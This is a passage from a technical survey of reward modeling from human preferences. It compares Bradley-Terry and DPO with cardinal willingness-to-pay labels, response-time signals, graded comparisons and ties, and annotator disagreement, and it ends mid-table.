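The proof needs only two models, two prompts and two people. Both people prefer Model A's answer to the first prompt and Model B's answer to the second, but they weigh the prompts differently. For example:

| | Value of A's advantage on prompt 1 | Value of B's advantage on prompt 2 | Better model overall |
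|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 10 | 1 | A |
| Second person | 1 | 10 | B |

The two people make the same choice on every pair, so their datasets are identical. A training method that receives identical datasets returns the same model, which is the wrong one for one of them. More comparisons would not help, because the two people would agree on those too. A method that picked at random would still be wrong at least half the time for one of them. (Whitfill and Slocum treat the preference as the developer's own, which avoids the separate problem of averaging welfare across different people.)

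The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible preference, but it does not show how often ordinal training picks the wrong model. It matters in practice only if training improves the answers to some prompts by making others worse. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run and found that the loss rose on 27% of them, although the average loss fell. Some of those losses may have risen because the model generalized poorly, rather than because of such a trade-off.

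### What choice frequencies can show

The proof assumes that people always choose the response they prefer. Real annotators are less consistent, and the standard reply to the proof is that their inconsistency shows how strong their preferences are. If 99.9% of annotators choose the medical correction and 60% choose each improvement in style, the Bradley-Terry score gaps are 6.9 and 0.4, and Model A is ahead by 6.9 to 0.8. The two people in the proof would also produce different data if each judged every pair many times.

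How often annotators choose one response over another also depends on how easy the difference is to see. Whitfill and Slocum compare two pairs of responses. In one, the responses are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong advice. If annotators choose the better response nearly every time in both pairs, the Bradley-Terry model assigns the two corrections equal value. It could even assign a higher value to the spelling correction. Suppose 99% of annotators choose the corrected spelling, but one in five misses the medical error and picks at random. The accurate health information is then chosen 90% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 2.2, compared with 4.6 for the spelling correction.

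Economists have models that separate value from ease of comparison. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) discusses a family of them in which each pair has its own comparison difficulty, $c(A,B)$. With logistic noise, a simple version is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\frac{u(A) - u(B)}{c(A,B)}\right)$$

where $u$ is the true value of a response. A gap of 1 with a difficulty of 1 and a gap of 10 with a difficulty of 10 both give 73%. If $c$ can take any positive value for each pair, then any values of $u$ in the right order fit the observed frequencies exactly, because a suitable $c$ absorbs the difference. In that case the frequencies determine only the order. The Bradley-Terry model gets sizes out of frequencies by setting $c$ to 1 for every pair. A milder assumption is that $c$ behaves like a distance, so that if A is easy to compare with B, and B with C, then A and C cannot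 be arbitrarily hard to compare. That narrows the possible sizes without settling them.

Even when difficulty is constant, how often people choose one option over another says little about the strength of their preference once nearly everyone agrees. In an experiment in *DAPPER* (2025), people compared pairs of robot motions and called about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable. Once the measured difference passed 0.3, every clear preference they gave was correct, so larger differences could not raise the frequency. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score gap of 7 produces about one dissenting choice in 1,100, and a gap of 10 about one in 22,000. If annotators click the wrong button 1% of the time, both gaps produce about 1% dissent.

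Measuring choice frequencies also requires repeated judgements, which most preference datasets lack. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They were less consistent when they had first called a response only slightly better, as the standard reply predicts, though the sample is small.

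The standard reply then depends on generalization from similar pairs, which works to some extent. In simulations, *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) found that the gaps Bradley-Terry reward models learned correlated with the true gaps. But similar pairs only show how often a given kind of improvement wins. If annotators almost always prefer corrected spelling and corrected medical advice, a reward model trained on thousands of pairs of each kind will give both a large gap. The comparisons also have to cover the relevant kinds of response. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the Bradley-Terry model and DPO identify reward differences only where the dataset contains comparisons.

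### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask for the size directly. Their annotators state the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. The reward model then learns from each amount, $w$, with a squared-error loss:

$$\big(r(\text{better}) - r(\text{worse}) - w\big)^2$$

This loss reaches zero when the gap equals the stated amount, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss never reaches zero. A single judgement can therefore give the medical correction a large gap and the spelling correction a small one, and an improvement worth $5 counts as much as five worth $1 each. A variant, which this section calls cardinal DPO, replaces the reward model's score gap with the one implied by the language model.

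They prove that RLHF with this loss always selects the best available model if the stated amounts equal the true differences and cover every prompt and response. The result depends on how much freedom is left in the scores. Two sets of scores put all possible models in the same order only if

$$r_1(x, y) = a\, r_2(x, y) + b(x)$$

for some positive number $a$. The term $b(x)$ leaves the level of each prompt's scores free, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The factor $a$ is the same for every prompt, which fixes how much one prompt matters relative to another. Ordinal comparisons allow a different factor for each prompt, and this is exactly how the two people in the proof differ.

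To test the idea, Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgements from five annotators, on responses from Chatbot Arena and a dataset that Anthropic published. They asked for some amounts in money and others relative to a reference improvement worth 1, and kept both kinds. The annotators reported that stating an amount made each judgement roughly 6–10% slower. One high value, 6.34, was for preferring a full answer about data structures to a "response" that consisted of a spreadsheet error code, which was probably a fault in the data rather than something a model wrote. A low value, 0.13, was for the difference between two adequate explanations of the term "nuclear family".

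They present two pieces of evidence that these amounts contain information about strength that the Bradley-Terry model misses. First, the distribution of amounts was more sharply peaked than a logistic distribution and had thinner tails. This is weak evidence, because the model requires logistic noise around each pair's gap, while the distribution pools thousands of pairs with different gaps. Second, cardinal DPO predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than ordinary DPO. But cardinal DPO is trained to reduce that error, so it would learn to make moderate predictions, which would lower its error, even if the amounts were pure noise.

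### Three experiments on willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum's first experiment is the most direct, because its two models differed on only three prompts, so people could compare them as wholes. Annotators chose a response and stated an amount for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Each training method produced a mixture of the two models, which counted as correct if it gave more weight to a model the annotator liked at least as much as the other. Over 401 trials, cardinal DPO was correct 90.3% of the time and DPO 83.3%.

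Cardinal DPO and DPO disagreed in only 48 trials. Cardinal DPO was right in 44 of these and DPO in 16, counting both as right in the 12 where the annotator was indifferent. Ordinary choices were therefore enough in five cases out of six. The extra accuracy is evidence that people's amounts match their own overall preferences, at least over three prompts. The effect may be exaggerated, though, because the team had piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after promising results.

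The second experiment simulated annotators with a reward model, which scored pairs of responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. Cardinal DPO used the exact difference between the two scores, while DPO used only which was higher. Both methods trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Cardinal DPO's average gain in reward over the starting model was 50% larger than DPO's, and after 2,000 training steps it had already passed the reward DPO reached after more than 14,000. Its advantage was largest on pairs with big score differences. Because these differences contained no noise and a reward model also scored the results, the experiment indicates what perfect cardinal data could add, and amounts given by human annotators would presumably add less.

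In the third experiment, the team repeated the training with the amounts that annotators had given. Most of the results concern how often a trained model's implied scores favoured the response that the annotator preferred, on held-out data:

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weight | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
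| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicts, overall accuracy was nearly equal, but cardinal DPO did better than DPO on important pairs and worse on style. Both methods did poorly in absolute terms, though. Guessing would get 50% on the unweighted measures, and both scored below that on differences of substance. On Arena-Hard, cardinal DPO won 55% more often than DPO but still lost the great majority of its comparisons. The two methods performed about equally on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

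The results also depended heavily on β, the setting that controls how far the model can move from its starting version. The table uses β = 0.1. At 0.01, overall accuracy was 65.0% for cardinal DPO and 50.0% for DPO. At 0.25, it was 34.0% for both. Cardinal DPO did better on the two weighted measures at all three settings, but the gap on the measure weighted by stated amounts ranged from 4 to 28 points.

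None of the experiments separates the benefit of the new data from the benefit of the new loss. Cardinal DPO replaces the logistic loss with squared error. A third model, trained with squared error but with the same amount for every pair, would have shown how much the amounts themselves contribute.

### Hypothetical payments and differences in wealth

The annotators never paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge that real payments would be better, but they cite a frequent finding in experimental economics that hypothetical amounts are not very different from real ones. Uniform exaggeration would do no harm, because if everyone stated double the true amount, every gap would double and the order of the models would stay the same. It would be more serious if people exaggerated some kinds of improvement more than others, for example by naming a high price for medical accuracy because that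 seems the responsible answer.

The annotators were also pricing answers to other people's questions, so they had little at stake. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' judgments often represent no genuine preference. Someone who has no idea what a better poem is worth can still type a number, and the squared-error loss treats it like any other. Asking the same person again a few days later would help identify such numbers.

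Wealth raises a different problem, because $5 means less to a rich annotator than to a poor one. Whitfill and Slocum assume that an extra dollar always has the same value to a given person. They then divide each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation, so that generous and thrifty annotators count equally. This removes the effect of income, but also any real difference in the importance of what the annotators judged. Suppose two annotators have the same income, but one judges medical answers and the other judges poems. The amounts have a standard deviation of $50 for the medical answers and $1 for the poems. After the division, a typical difference between two poems counts as much as a typical difference between two medical answers.

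Assigning prompts to annotators at random would mostly prevent this. Giving several annotators the same pairs would let researchers check for it, but each pair in the training data had only one annotator. On a small separate set, annotators agreed about 67% of the time, slightly less than InstructGPT's annotators did. Real payments would add another problem, because nobody can pay more than they have, however serious the error.

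### Asking which pair is easier to judge

People can also indicate how strong a preference is without giving a number. In *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use distinguishability queries, which show an annotator two pairs at once. The annotator says which pair is easier to tell apart, then gives a preference for that pair only. If larger differences in preference are easier to see, the annotator's choice of pair shows which difference is larger.

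Ranking the gaps between scores by size can be enough to determine how large they are relative to each other. Suppose an annotator prefers response A to B and B to C. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 fit these choices, and so do scores of 3, 2 and 0. If the annotator also finds A and B easier to tell apart than B and C, only the first set fits. Comparing gaps among more responses narrows the possibilities further. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 theorem by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet, which implies that if the set of options is rich enough and the answers are consistent, the order of the gaps determines every score once a zero and a unit are chosen.

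*Comparing Comparisons* tested these queries on tasks in which simulated robots learn to move or handle objects. The system learned faster than earlier methods, and its questions were easier for people to answer. In such tasks, a larger difference in behaviour is usually easier to see. But in text, a spelling correction can be easier to spot than a corrected drug dose, so an annotator who answered honestly would rank the spelling gap as larger. Asking which improvement matters more would avoid this problem, but annotators would find that question harder.

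### Response times

The time an annotator takes to choose costs almost nothing to record, and people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model. A person who compares A and B accumulates evidence, which drifts towards the better option at a speed $v$ and also fluctuates at random. When the total reaches $a$ the person chooses A, and when it reaches $-a$ the person chooses B. A high $a$ means a cautious person. If $v$ equals the difference in value between the options, then, as Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, set out,

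$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2av}}, \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{a \tanh(av)}{v}$$

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a score gap of $2av$. The second adds information that choices lack. The table below takes $a = 1$. Its last column gives the number of judgements needed to estimate $v$ from choices alone, divided by the number needed from choices and times together. This ratio follows from applying Sawarni and colleagues' formulas for the variance of the estimates to repeated judgements of one pair.

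| Strength $v$ | Chance of choosing A | Average decision time | Judgements needed without times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 1.2 times as many |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 times |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 6.8 times |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 186 times |

Response times add little when preferences are weak. When preferences are strong, nearly every choice is the same, but the average response time continues to fall as they get stronger, and would halve if $v$ rose from 4 to 8. Sawarni and colleagues prove that for linear reward models, the variance of estimates from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but only linearly when response times are also used.

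When $a = 1$, $v$ equals the average choice (counting A as +1 and B as −1) divided by the average time. With one judgement per pair nobody knows the average time, so a second model has to predict it, and errors in its predictions could distort the scores. Sawarni and colleagues designed a loss that mostly avoids this:

$$\big(Y - (T - t)\,\tilde{r} - r\,t\big)^2$$

Here $Y$ is the choice, $T$ the recorded time, $t$ the predicted average time, $r$ the score gap to be learned and $\tilde{r}$ a rough first estimate of it. If $t$ is too high by $\delta$, the middle term adds $\delta\tilde{r}$ and the last subtracts $\delta r$, so the two errors nearly cancel. In experiments on artificial data and on pairs of generated images, this loss gave more accurate scores than training on choices alone. But the drift-diffusion model generated both the choices and the times in these experiments, so they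 could not test whether people's choices and times follow that model.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, derive a weight for each response time such that the choice multiplied by its weight equals $v$ on average. A single judgement therefore gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of strength. Their method also estimates $a$ from the data, provided it is the same for everyone, and recovers the average preference of a group of anonymous people who each choose only once. It worked on real decisions from an experiment in which people chose between payments now and later. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows that a model which sees only a few people's choices as examples cannot always adapt to a new kind of person, and that adding response times removes this limitation. Both methods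 rely on the drift-diffusion model.

An annotator may spend most of the recorded time reading two long responses, whereas choosing between two sums of money takes little reading. Echenique and colleagues note that standard preference datasets for language models do not yet log response times. MultiPref, which has four judgements of each pair from a pool of 227 crowdworkers, does include them, and Kaufmann and colleagues used it to test their method, ResponseRank. Because people work at different speeds, ResponseRank uses only the order of each annotator's own response times. It trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to the pairs that the annotator decided faster. In simulations, it matched the Bradley-Terry model with 61–83% of the data.

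On MultiPref it did worse than the Bradley-Terry model. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests whether they pick the better response, were:

| Signal of strength | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |

Response times were no more useful than random numbers. MultiPref's annotators also had to record the strength of each preference, judge separate qualities and justify their choices, which may have hidden any link between time and strength. Within one annotator's judgements, response time typically had a correlation of 0.47 with the length of the text and only −0.08 with agreement. Simpler annotation tasks might give better results, but a fast decision can also mean that the difference was obvious. An annotator may spot a spelling mistake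 at once but need a minute to find a more serious error, such as a wrong dose.

Agreement among annotators measures how often they choose one response over the other, so the higher score from using it supports collecting several judgements of each pair. Kaufmann and colleagues found that with agreement as the signal, their method needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the Bradley-Terry model's final score. When they used agreement more obviously, as a target probability in the Bradley-Terry loss, the score rose by only 0.5 points, which could have been due to chance. These scores come from RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model ranks responses correctly, not whether it gives a medical correction more weight than a spelling correction.

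## Graded comparisons and ties

A graded comparison records only which response an annotator chose and how strongly they preferred it. Picking a level from a short list is easier than naming a price, as Whitfill and Slocum's annotators had to. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected labels on three levels and gave annotators written rules for using them. Annotators were to choose "slightly better" for matters of taste and minor differences in clarity or formatting, and "much better" when one response was correct and the other was not.

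An annotator who followed these rules would give a corrected drug dose a 3 and a moved comma a 1. The scale still compresses large differences. Whitfill and Slocum valued their medical correction at 500 times as much as an improvement in style, but the three-level scale allows a ratio of at most 3 to 1. If a developer added up the ratings, the model with the sound medical advice would beat a rival with two improvements in style but lose to one with four.

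### Three losses

Let $d$ be the reward model's score gap, chosen minus rejected, and let $m$ be the level, from 1 to 3. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss ignores $m$. Meta's researchers introduced a margin loss for Llama 2, and Wang and colleagues added a scaled loss:

$$\text{ordinary: } -\log \sigma(d) \qquad \text{margin: } -\log \sigma(d - m) \qquad \text{scaled: } -m \log \sigma(d)$$

Suppose an annotator rated the chosen response much better ($m = 3$) and the reward model scores it 1 point higher than the rejected one ($d = 1$). The ordinary loss is 0.31, the margin loss 2.13 and the scaled loss 0.94. The margin loss subtracts 3 from the 1-point gap, which gives −2. So although the reward model prefers the right response, its margin loss equals the ordinary loss for a reward model that prefers the wrong response by 2 points.

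Wang and colleagues warn that such a high loss could move a model away from correct predictions. That cannot happen on the pair itself, because the margin loss always falls as the gap widens, so any harm would have to come through other pairs. The slope of the loss also matters more than its height, since the slope determines how hard a record pushes its two scores apart. For $m = 3$, the losses and slopes are:

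| Score gap $d$ | Ordinary: loss (push) | Margin: loss (push) | Scaled: loss (push) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.69 (0.50) | 0.15 (0.14) |
| 1 | 0.31 (0.27) | 2.13 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.81) |
| −1 | 1.31 (0.73) | 4.02 (0.98) | 3.94 (2.19) |
| −3 | 3.05 (0.95) | 6.00 (1.00) | 9.15 (2.86) |

At a gap of 1, the margin and scaled losses have gradients of almost equal size. At a gap of 3, the margin loss still has a gradient, while the scaled loss has almost none. On a serious mistake, the scaled loss has a gradient almost three times as large as the margin loss.

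The two losses also treat strength differently. Suppose 73% of annotators prefer A, 27% prefer B, and all of them say "much better". The scaled loss multiplies the terms for both preferences by 3, so the best gap between the two scores is still 1, the same as without levels. The level matters only when the reward model cannot fit every pair, in which case this pair counts for more. Under the margin loss the best gap is about 3.5, so a stronger label produces a larger difference in score, but the developer has to decide in advance how large.

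### HelpSteer2-Preference

To build this dataset, NVIDIA's annotators read a prompt and two responses and rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose a preference level and explained the choice in writing. Three to five annotators judged each pair. They could reject both responses as invalid, but they could not call a tie.

At first the annotators agreed only moderately about levels, with a weighted kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar labels for each pair and rounded their average. They dropped 10% of pairs because the three labels spanned more than two points, and 22% of the rest because the average rounded to zero. The remaining 7,118 pairs had a kappa of 0.88, although discarding the dissenting labels was bound to raise it.

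The team trained reward models on this data, starting from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs with known answers:

| Training data and loss | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ordinary loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then comparisons with ordinary loss | 92.7 |
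| Ratings, then comparisons with margin loss | 93.0 |
| Ratings, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7 |

Because the ratings and comparisons cover the same responses, we can also use the table to test the old argument that people compare better than they rate. The best model trained on comparisons alone scored 92.7, and the one trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. If the comparison models had ignored the levels, ratings would have looked better by 1.5 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the label. However, the annotators rated both responses before comparing them, so the experiment does not show what they would have chosen without rating first.

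The comparisons added information to the ratings. Annotators had a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. The combined model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.9 when the team replaced the comparisons with pairs derived from the ratings.

Differences of about one point are fragile, though, because the team used RewardBench both to choose the best of a few saved versions of each model and to report that version's score. Removing high-disagreement pairs from the data mattered about as much as the choice of loss, since putting them back lowered the best model's score from 93.7 to 92.7. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, later dismissed RewardBench as saturated and flawed, partly because the correct answers to its mathematics problems had distinctive formatting. Like RewardBench 2, RewardBench also tests only the order of the scores, not the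 size of the gaps between them.

Each of the three losses has a DPO version, in which $d$ is the gap implied by the language model. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, these versions hardly differed. On Arena-Hard, the ordinary version won 52.8% of comparisons, the margin version 52.6% and the scaled version 52.9%, with uncertainties of nearly 3 points. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, found a slightly bigger difference on the larger HelpSteer3 dataset. With a reward model as judge, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with margins beat its ordinary DPO counterpart 58% of the time on one set of prompts and 55% on another. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with margins won about 50.5% of the time on both. Each result comes from a single training run.

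### Learning where each level begins

Developers choose margins and scale factors by hand, and neither loss comes from a model of how annotators pick a level. For margins, Khorasani and colleagues explain that $\sigma(d - m)$ is the probability that an annotator perceives a difference greater than $m$. A difference greater than 3 is also greater than 1, so these events overlap, and their probabilities cannot serve as the probabilities of separate labels.

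Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, turn instead to ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. The annotator perceives the score gap plus logistic noise, as in the derivation of the Bradley-Terry model. The label depends on where the perceived difference falls among three thresholds, $\zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \zeta_3$, and their mirror images below zero:

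$$P(\text{slightly better}) = \sigma(\zeta_2 - d) - \sigma(\zeta_1 - d), \qquad P(\text{much better}) = 1 - \sigma(\zeta_3 - d)$$

Training adjusts the thresholds and the reward model together to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, so nobody has to assume that the levels are equally spaced. With thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 3, the model predicts:

| Label | Gap of 0 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
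|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | 5% | 12% | 50% |
| A better | 14% | 26% | 32% |
| A slightly better | 20% | 24% | 11% |
| Tie | 24% | 20% | 5% |
| B better, at any level | 38% | 18% | 3% |

Under this model, a "slightly better" label is unlikely when the gap between two scores is very large, so training on that label can narrow the gap, whereas the other three losses can only widen it.

If the reward model places every training pair in the correct interval, each doubling of all the scores and thresholds lowers the loss further. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that no finite solution exists in this case, and they add a penalty on large thresholds to stop the scores and thresholds from growing without limit. The penalty therefore influences the overall scale of the scores.

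A Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained this way on HelpSteer3 predicted the exact level for about 55% of validation pairs and came within one level for 85%. On the HelpSteer2 test set, the same method got 29.7% exactly right and 72.5% within one level. When the team trained reward models with other losses and fitted the thresholds afterwards, the best results were 16.1% and 48.7%. A model that always answered "tie" would be exactly right for about 22% of pairs in HelpSteer2 as a whole and within one level for about 55%. Ordinal regression does better than this baseline, but the models with thresholds fitted afterwards do worse.

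In comparisons with simpler losses for training reward models, the method's main version had the best overall score in 7 of 12 cases, which covered three starting models, two datasets and two benchmarks. Margin, scaled or similar losses had the best score in four of the other five. To test robustness, Afsharrad and colleagues randomly moved training labels up or down by one level. Even when they moved every label, the RewardBench average stayed between 81% and 85%, compared with 84% for the original labels. They think the learned thresholds absorbed the errors. The result also suggests that scores on this benchmark hardly depend on the exact levels.

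### What a tie adds

Developers usually forbid ties or discard them. The HelpSteer2 team forbade them so that annotators would look harder for small differences. The team also told annotators to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers, so some near-ties entered the data as preferences for brevity.

In ordinal regression, a tie is the middle interval:

$$P(\text{tie}) = \sigma(\zeta_1 - d) - \sigma(-\zeta_1 - d)$$

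With only wins, losses and ties, this is an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published in 1967. Ties are most probable at a gap of zero, so a recorded tie pulls the two scores together. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, use a simpler rule that counts a tie as half a win for each response:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2} \log \sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2} \log \sigma(-d)$$

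This loss is also lowest at $d = 0$. In their experiments, reward models learned better when a certain proportion of the training pairs were ties, with the total number of pairs held constant.

The same rule works in DPO, where a gap of zero means that training has not changed the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. A tie therefore adds a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. At a gap of 0.14, as in the earlier DPO example, a tie pushes the gap towards zero with a strength of 0.03, while a win for the first response would widen it with a strength of 0.47. At a gap of 2, the strengths are 0.38 for the tie and 0.12 for the win. So ties barely slow DPO at first and mainly stop it from building large gaps between responses that people consider equal.

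Breaking ties with a coin flip would give the same loss on average. But most pairs appear only once, so DPO would train the model to favor a randomly chosen response in each tied pair.

A tie also does not show whether the two responses were equally good or equally bad. DPO would preserve the ratio between two dangerous answers just as it would between two excellent ones. HelpSteer2's "neither response is valid" option identifies the worst of these cases, but the team left those labels out. A zero in HelpSteer2 means that annotators took opposite sides, not that they were indifferent, because none of them could choose a tie.

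### Why finer labels can reduce error

Liu and colleagues extend the half-win rule to levels. They code each label as a number $Z$ between 0 and 1, such as 1 for "A is better", 0.75 for "A is slightly better" and 0.5 for a tie, and train with

$$-Z \log \sigma(d) - (1 - Z) \log \sigma(-d)$$

Their argument holds only if, for every pair, the average label equals the share of people who prefer A. Because the loss is linear in $Z$, its expected value is then the same whether annotators have two options or five, and unlimited data would lead to the same reward model. Finer labels help when data are limited, because they vary less around the average. If 80% of people prefer A, a binary label is 1 with probability 0.8, and its variance is 0.16. An annotator with a tie option could keep the same average by choosing A 60% of the time and a tie 40% of the time, which would reduce the variance to 0.06.

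From this, Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels give an equal or lower Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a family of models can fit random noise. A lower value gives a tighter bound on the error for new pairs. In their experiments, reward models trained on finer labels were more accurate, including on kinds of data not seen in training.

The condition is hard to meet because annotators are judging how much better a response is, not how many people would prefer it. Nearly everyone prefers a response with its spelling corrected, but "slightly better" is still the sensible label. Coding that label as 0.75 gives a best gap of 1.1, whereas choices that went 99% one way would give 4.6. A developer may want the smaller gap, but the labels then don't meet the condition, so the theorem doesn't apply.

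Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. If annotators can estimate such percentages, this would satisfy the condition. But the levels would then measure expected agreement, and nearly everyone can prefer a response that is only trivially better.

### Do the levels contain information?

Khorasani and colleagues audited the labels in HelpSteer3, which has more than 40,000 pairs. They hid one annotator's label at a time, kept the cases in which the remaining annotators all preferred the same response, and checked whether the hidden label favoured it too. It did in 96.35% of the 3,236 cases where the visible labels averaged 1.5 or less, and in all 3,929 cases where they averaged more. They conclude that stronger labels predict agreement, but add that the audit does not show that the levels are equally spaced and cannot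 distinguish a large difference in value from one that is merely easy to see.

The main finding is also weaker than it looks, because NVIDIA filtered these labels before releasing them. As with HelpSteer2, the team kept the three most similar labels for each pair and removed the pair if they spanned more than two points. If both visible labels are +2, even a hidden label of −1 would make the span 3 and remove the pair. The scale has no zero, so the hidden label must be positive. The hidden label can have the opposite sign only when both visible labels are +1 and it is −1, or the reverse. The perfect agreement at higher levels therefore follows from the filter, and a fair test would need the unfiltered labels.

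HelpSteer2's ratings are better evidence. The two responses' helpfulness ratings differed by 3 or 4 points in about 93% of strong preferences, and by 1 point in 58% of slight preferences. The same people gave both the ratings and the preferences, though, and may have tried to make them consistent.

Levels may also mean different things to different groups of annotators. In HelpSteer3, labels for general, scientific and coding prompts cluster around +2 and −2, while labels for multilingual prompts, which came from a different company's annotators, cluster around zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the two companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. If training is the reason, a single set of margins or thresholds would be wrong for at least one group.

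### When it helps to discard the levels

Some developers collect levels and then ignore most of them. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta recorded four levels for Llama 3, merged the top two and dropped all the pairs in the other two. *When Less Is More* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) proves that reducing graded labels to plain choices can improve a ranking. The proof covers a simple counting method that adds up either the signed levels, such as +3 for "A is much better" and −1 for "B is slightly better", or the plain choices, each counted as +1 or −1. As the number of comparisons grows, the error rate falls faster with plain choices and eventually becomes negligible next to the error rate with levels.

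The proof assumes that the difference between two items affects which one wins but not the level the annotator then gives the winner. "Much better" is therefore just as likely for a near-tie as for a huge difference, so the levels are noise. Suppose A wins 60% of the time and every winner gets a level of 1 or 3 at random. After 100 comparisons, adding up the levels puts B ahead about 3.2% of the time, while counting wins puts B ahead about 1.7% of the time.

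The result reverses when the levels reflect real differences. If A's wins are still a mixture of 1s and 3s but B's wins are all 1s, the sum of the levels gives the wrong answer less than once in a million. In HelpSteer2, strong preferences usually went with large differences in helpfulness ratings, so real levels are probably closer to this case.

The theorem also depends on adding levels as if they were amounts. A method based on Xu and colleagues' own probability model would lose nothing by keeping the levels, because the likelihood splits into one part for the choice and another for the level, and only the first depends on the items' scores. The scaled loss does add levels. When annotators judge one pair repeatedly, the score gap that minimizes this loss is the logarithm of the ratio of A's total level to B's, which is positive exactly when the signed levels sum to more than zero. So the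 scaled loss has the same weakness if levels are noise, at least for pairs with many judgements and no ties, as the theorem requires, but most preference datasets have only a few judgements per pair.

Xu and colleagues also tested the two methods on film ratings. For each pair of popular films, they added up either the differences between each viewer's two ratings or just the signs of those differences, then used the total to predict which film other viewers would rate higher. Adding up the signs gave better predictions. But the test favours that method because it counts every viewer's preference equally, however strong. If 60 viewers slightly prefer one film and 40 strongly prefer the other, adding up the signs correctly identifies the majority's favourite, while adding up the differences identifies the film with the higher average rating. For a developer who wants one serious correction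 to outweigh several small improvements, the average is closer to the right target.

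## Unstated context and annotators who disagree

Annotators' tastes differ, but a reward model's training data usually don't record who gave each label. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is not part of the reward model's input.

Hidden context includes the purpose of the judgement as well as the annotator's identity. For HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, annotators chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. A reward model trained on the merged data receives no indication of which question an annotator was answering. Instructions also affect the labels. HelpSteer2's annotators were told to favour the shorter of two equal answers, and might have chosen differently without that rule. One person may also weigh accuracy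 against tone differently from one pair to the next. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that changes in an annotator's own state during the work distort the labels.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out. This slightly improves its answers for most users, but poorer students lose information they badly need.

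### When a minority cares more

Response A omits the grants, and response B explains them. Suppose 80% of users prefer A by 0.1 units of utility, and 20% prefer B by 1.0. If each person's less-liked response is worth 0, A has an average utility of 0.08 and B has 0.20. But if everyone always chooses their favourite, A wins 80% of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model scores it 1.4 points higher than B.

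The data would be identical if the 80% preferred A by 1.0 and the 20% preferred B by 0.1, but A would then be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Their proof concerns different people weighing the same responses, whereas Whitfill and Slocum's concerned one person weighing different prompts.

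Inconsistent choices help here, as they do for a single person. Suppose each person follows the Bradley-Terry model, with utilities multiplied by a number β that measures how consistently people choose. (This β has nothing to do with the penalty weight in RLHF and DPO.)

| β | Chance that a majority member chooses A | Chance that a minority member chooses A | A's overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
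| 1 | 52% | 27% | 47% |
| 5 | 62% | 0.7% | 50% |
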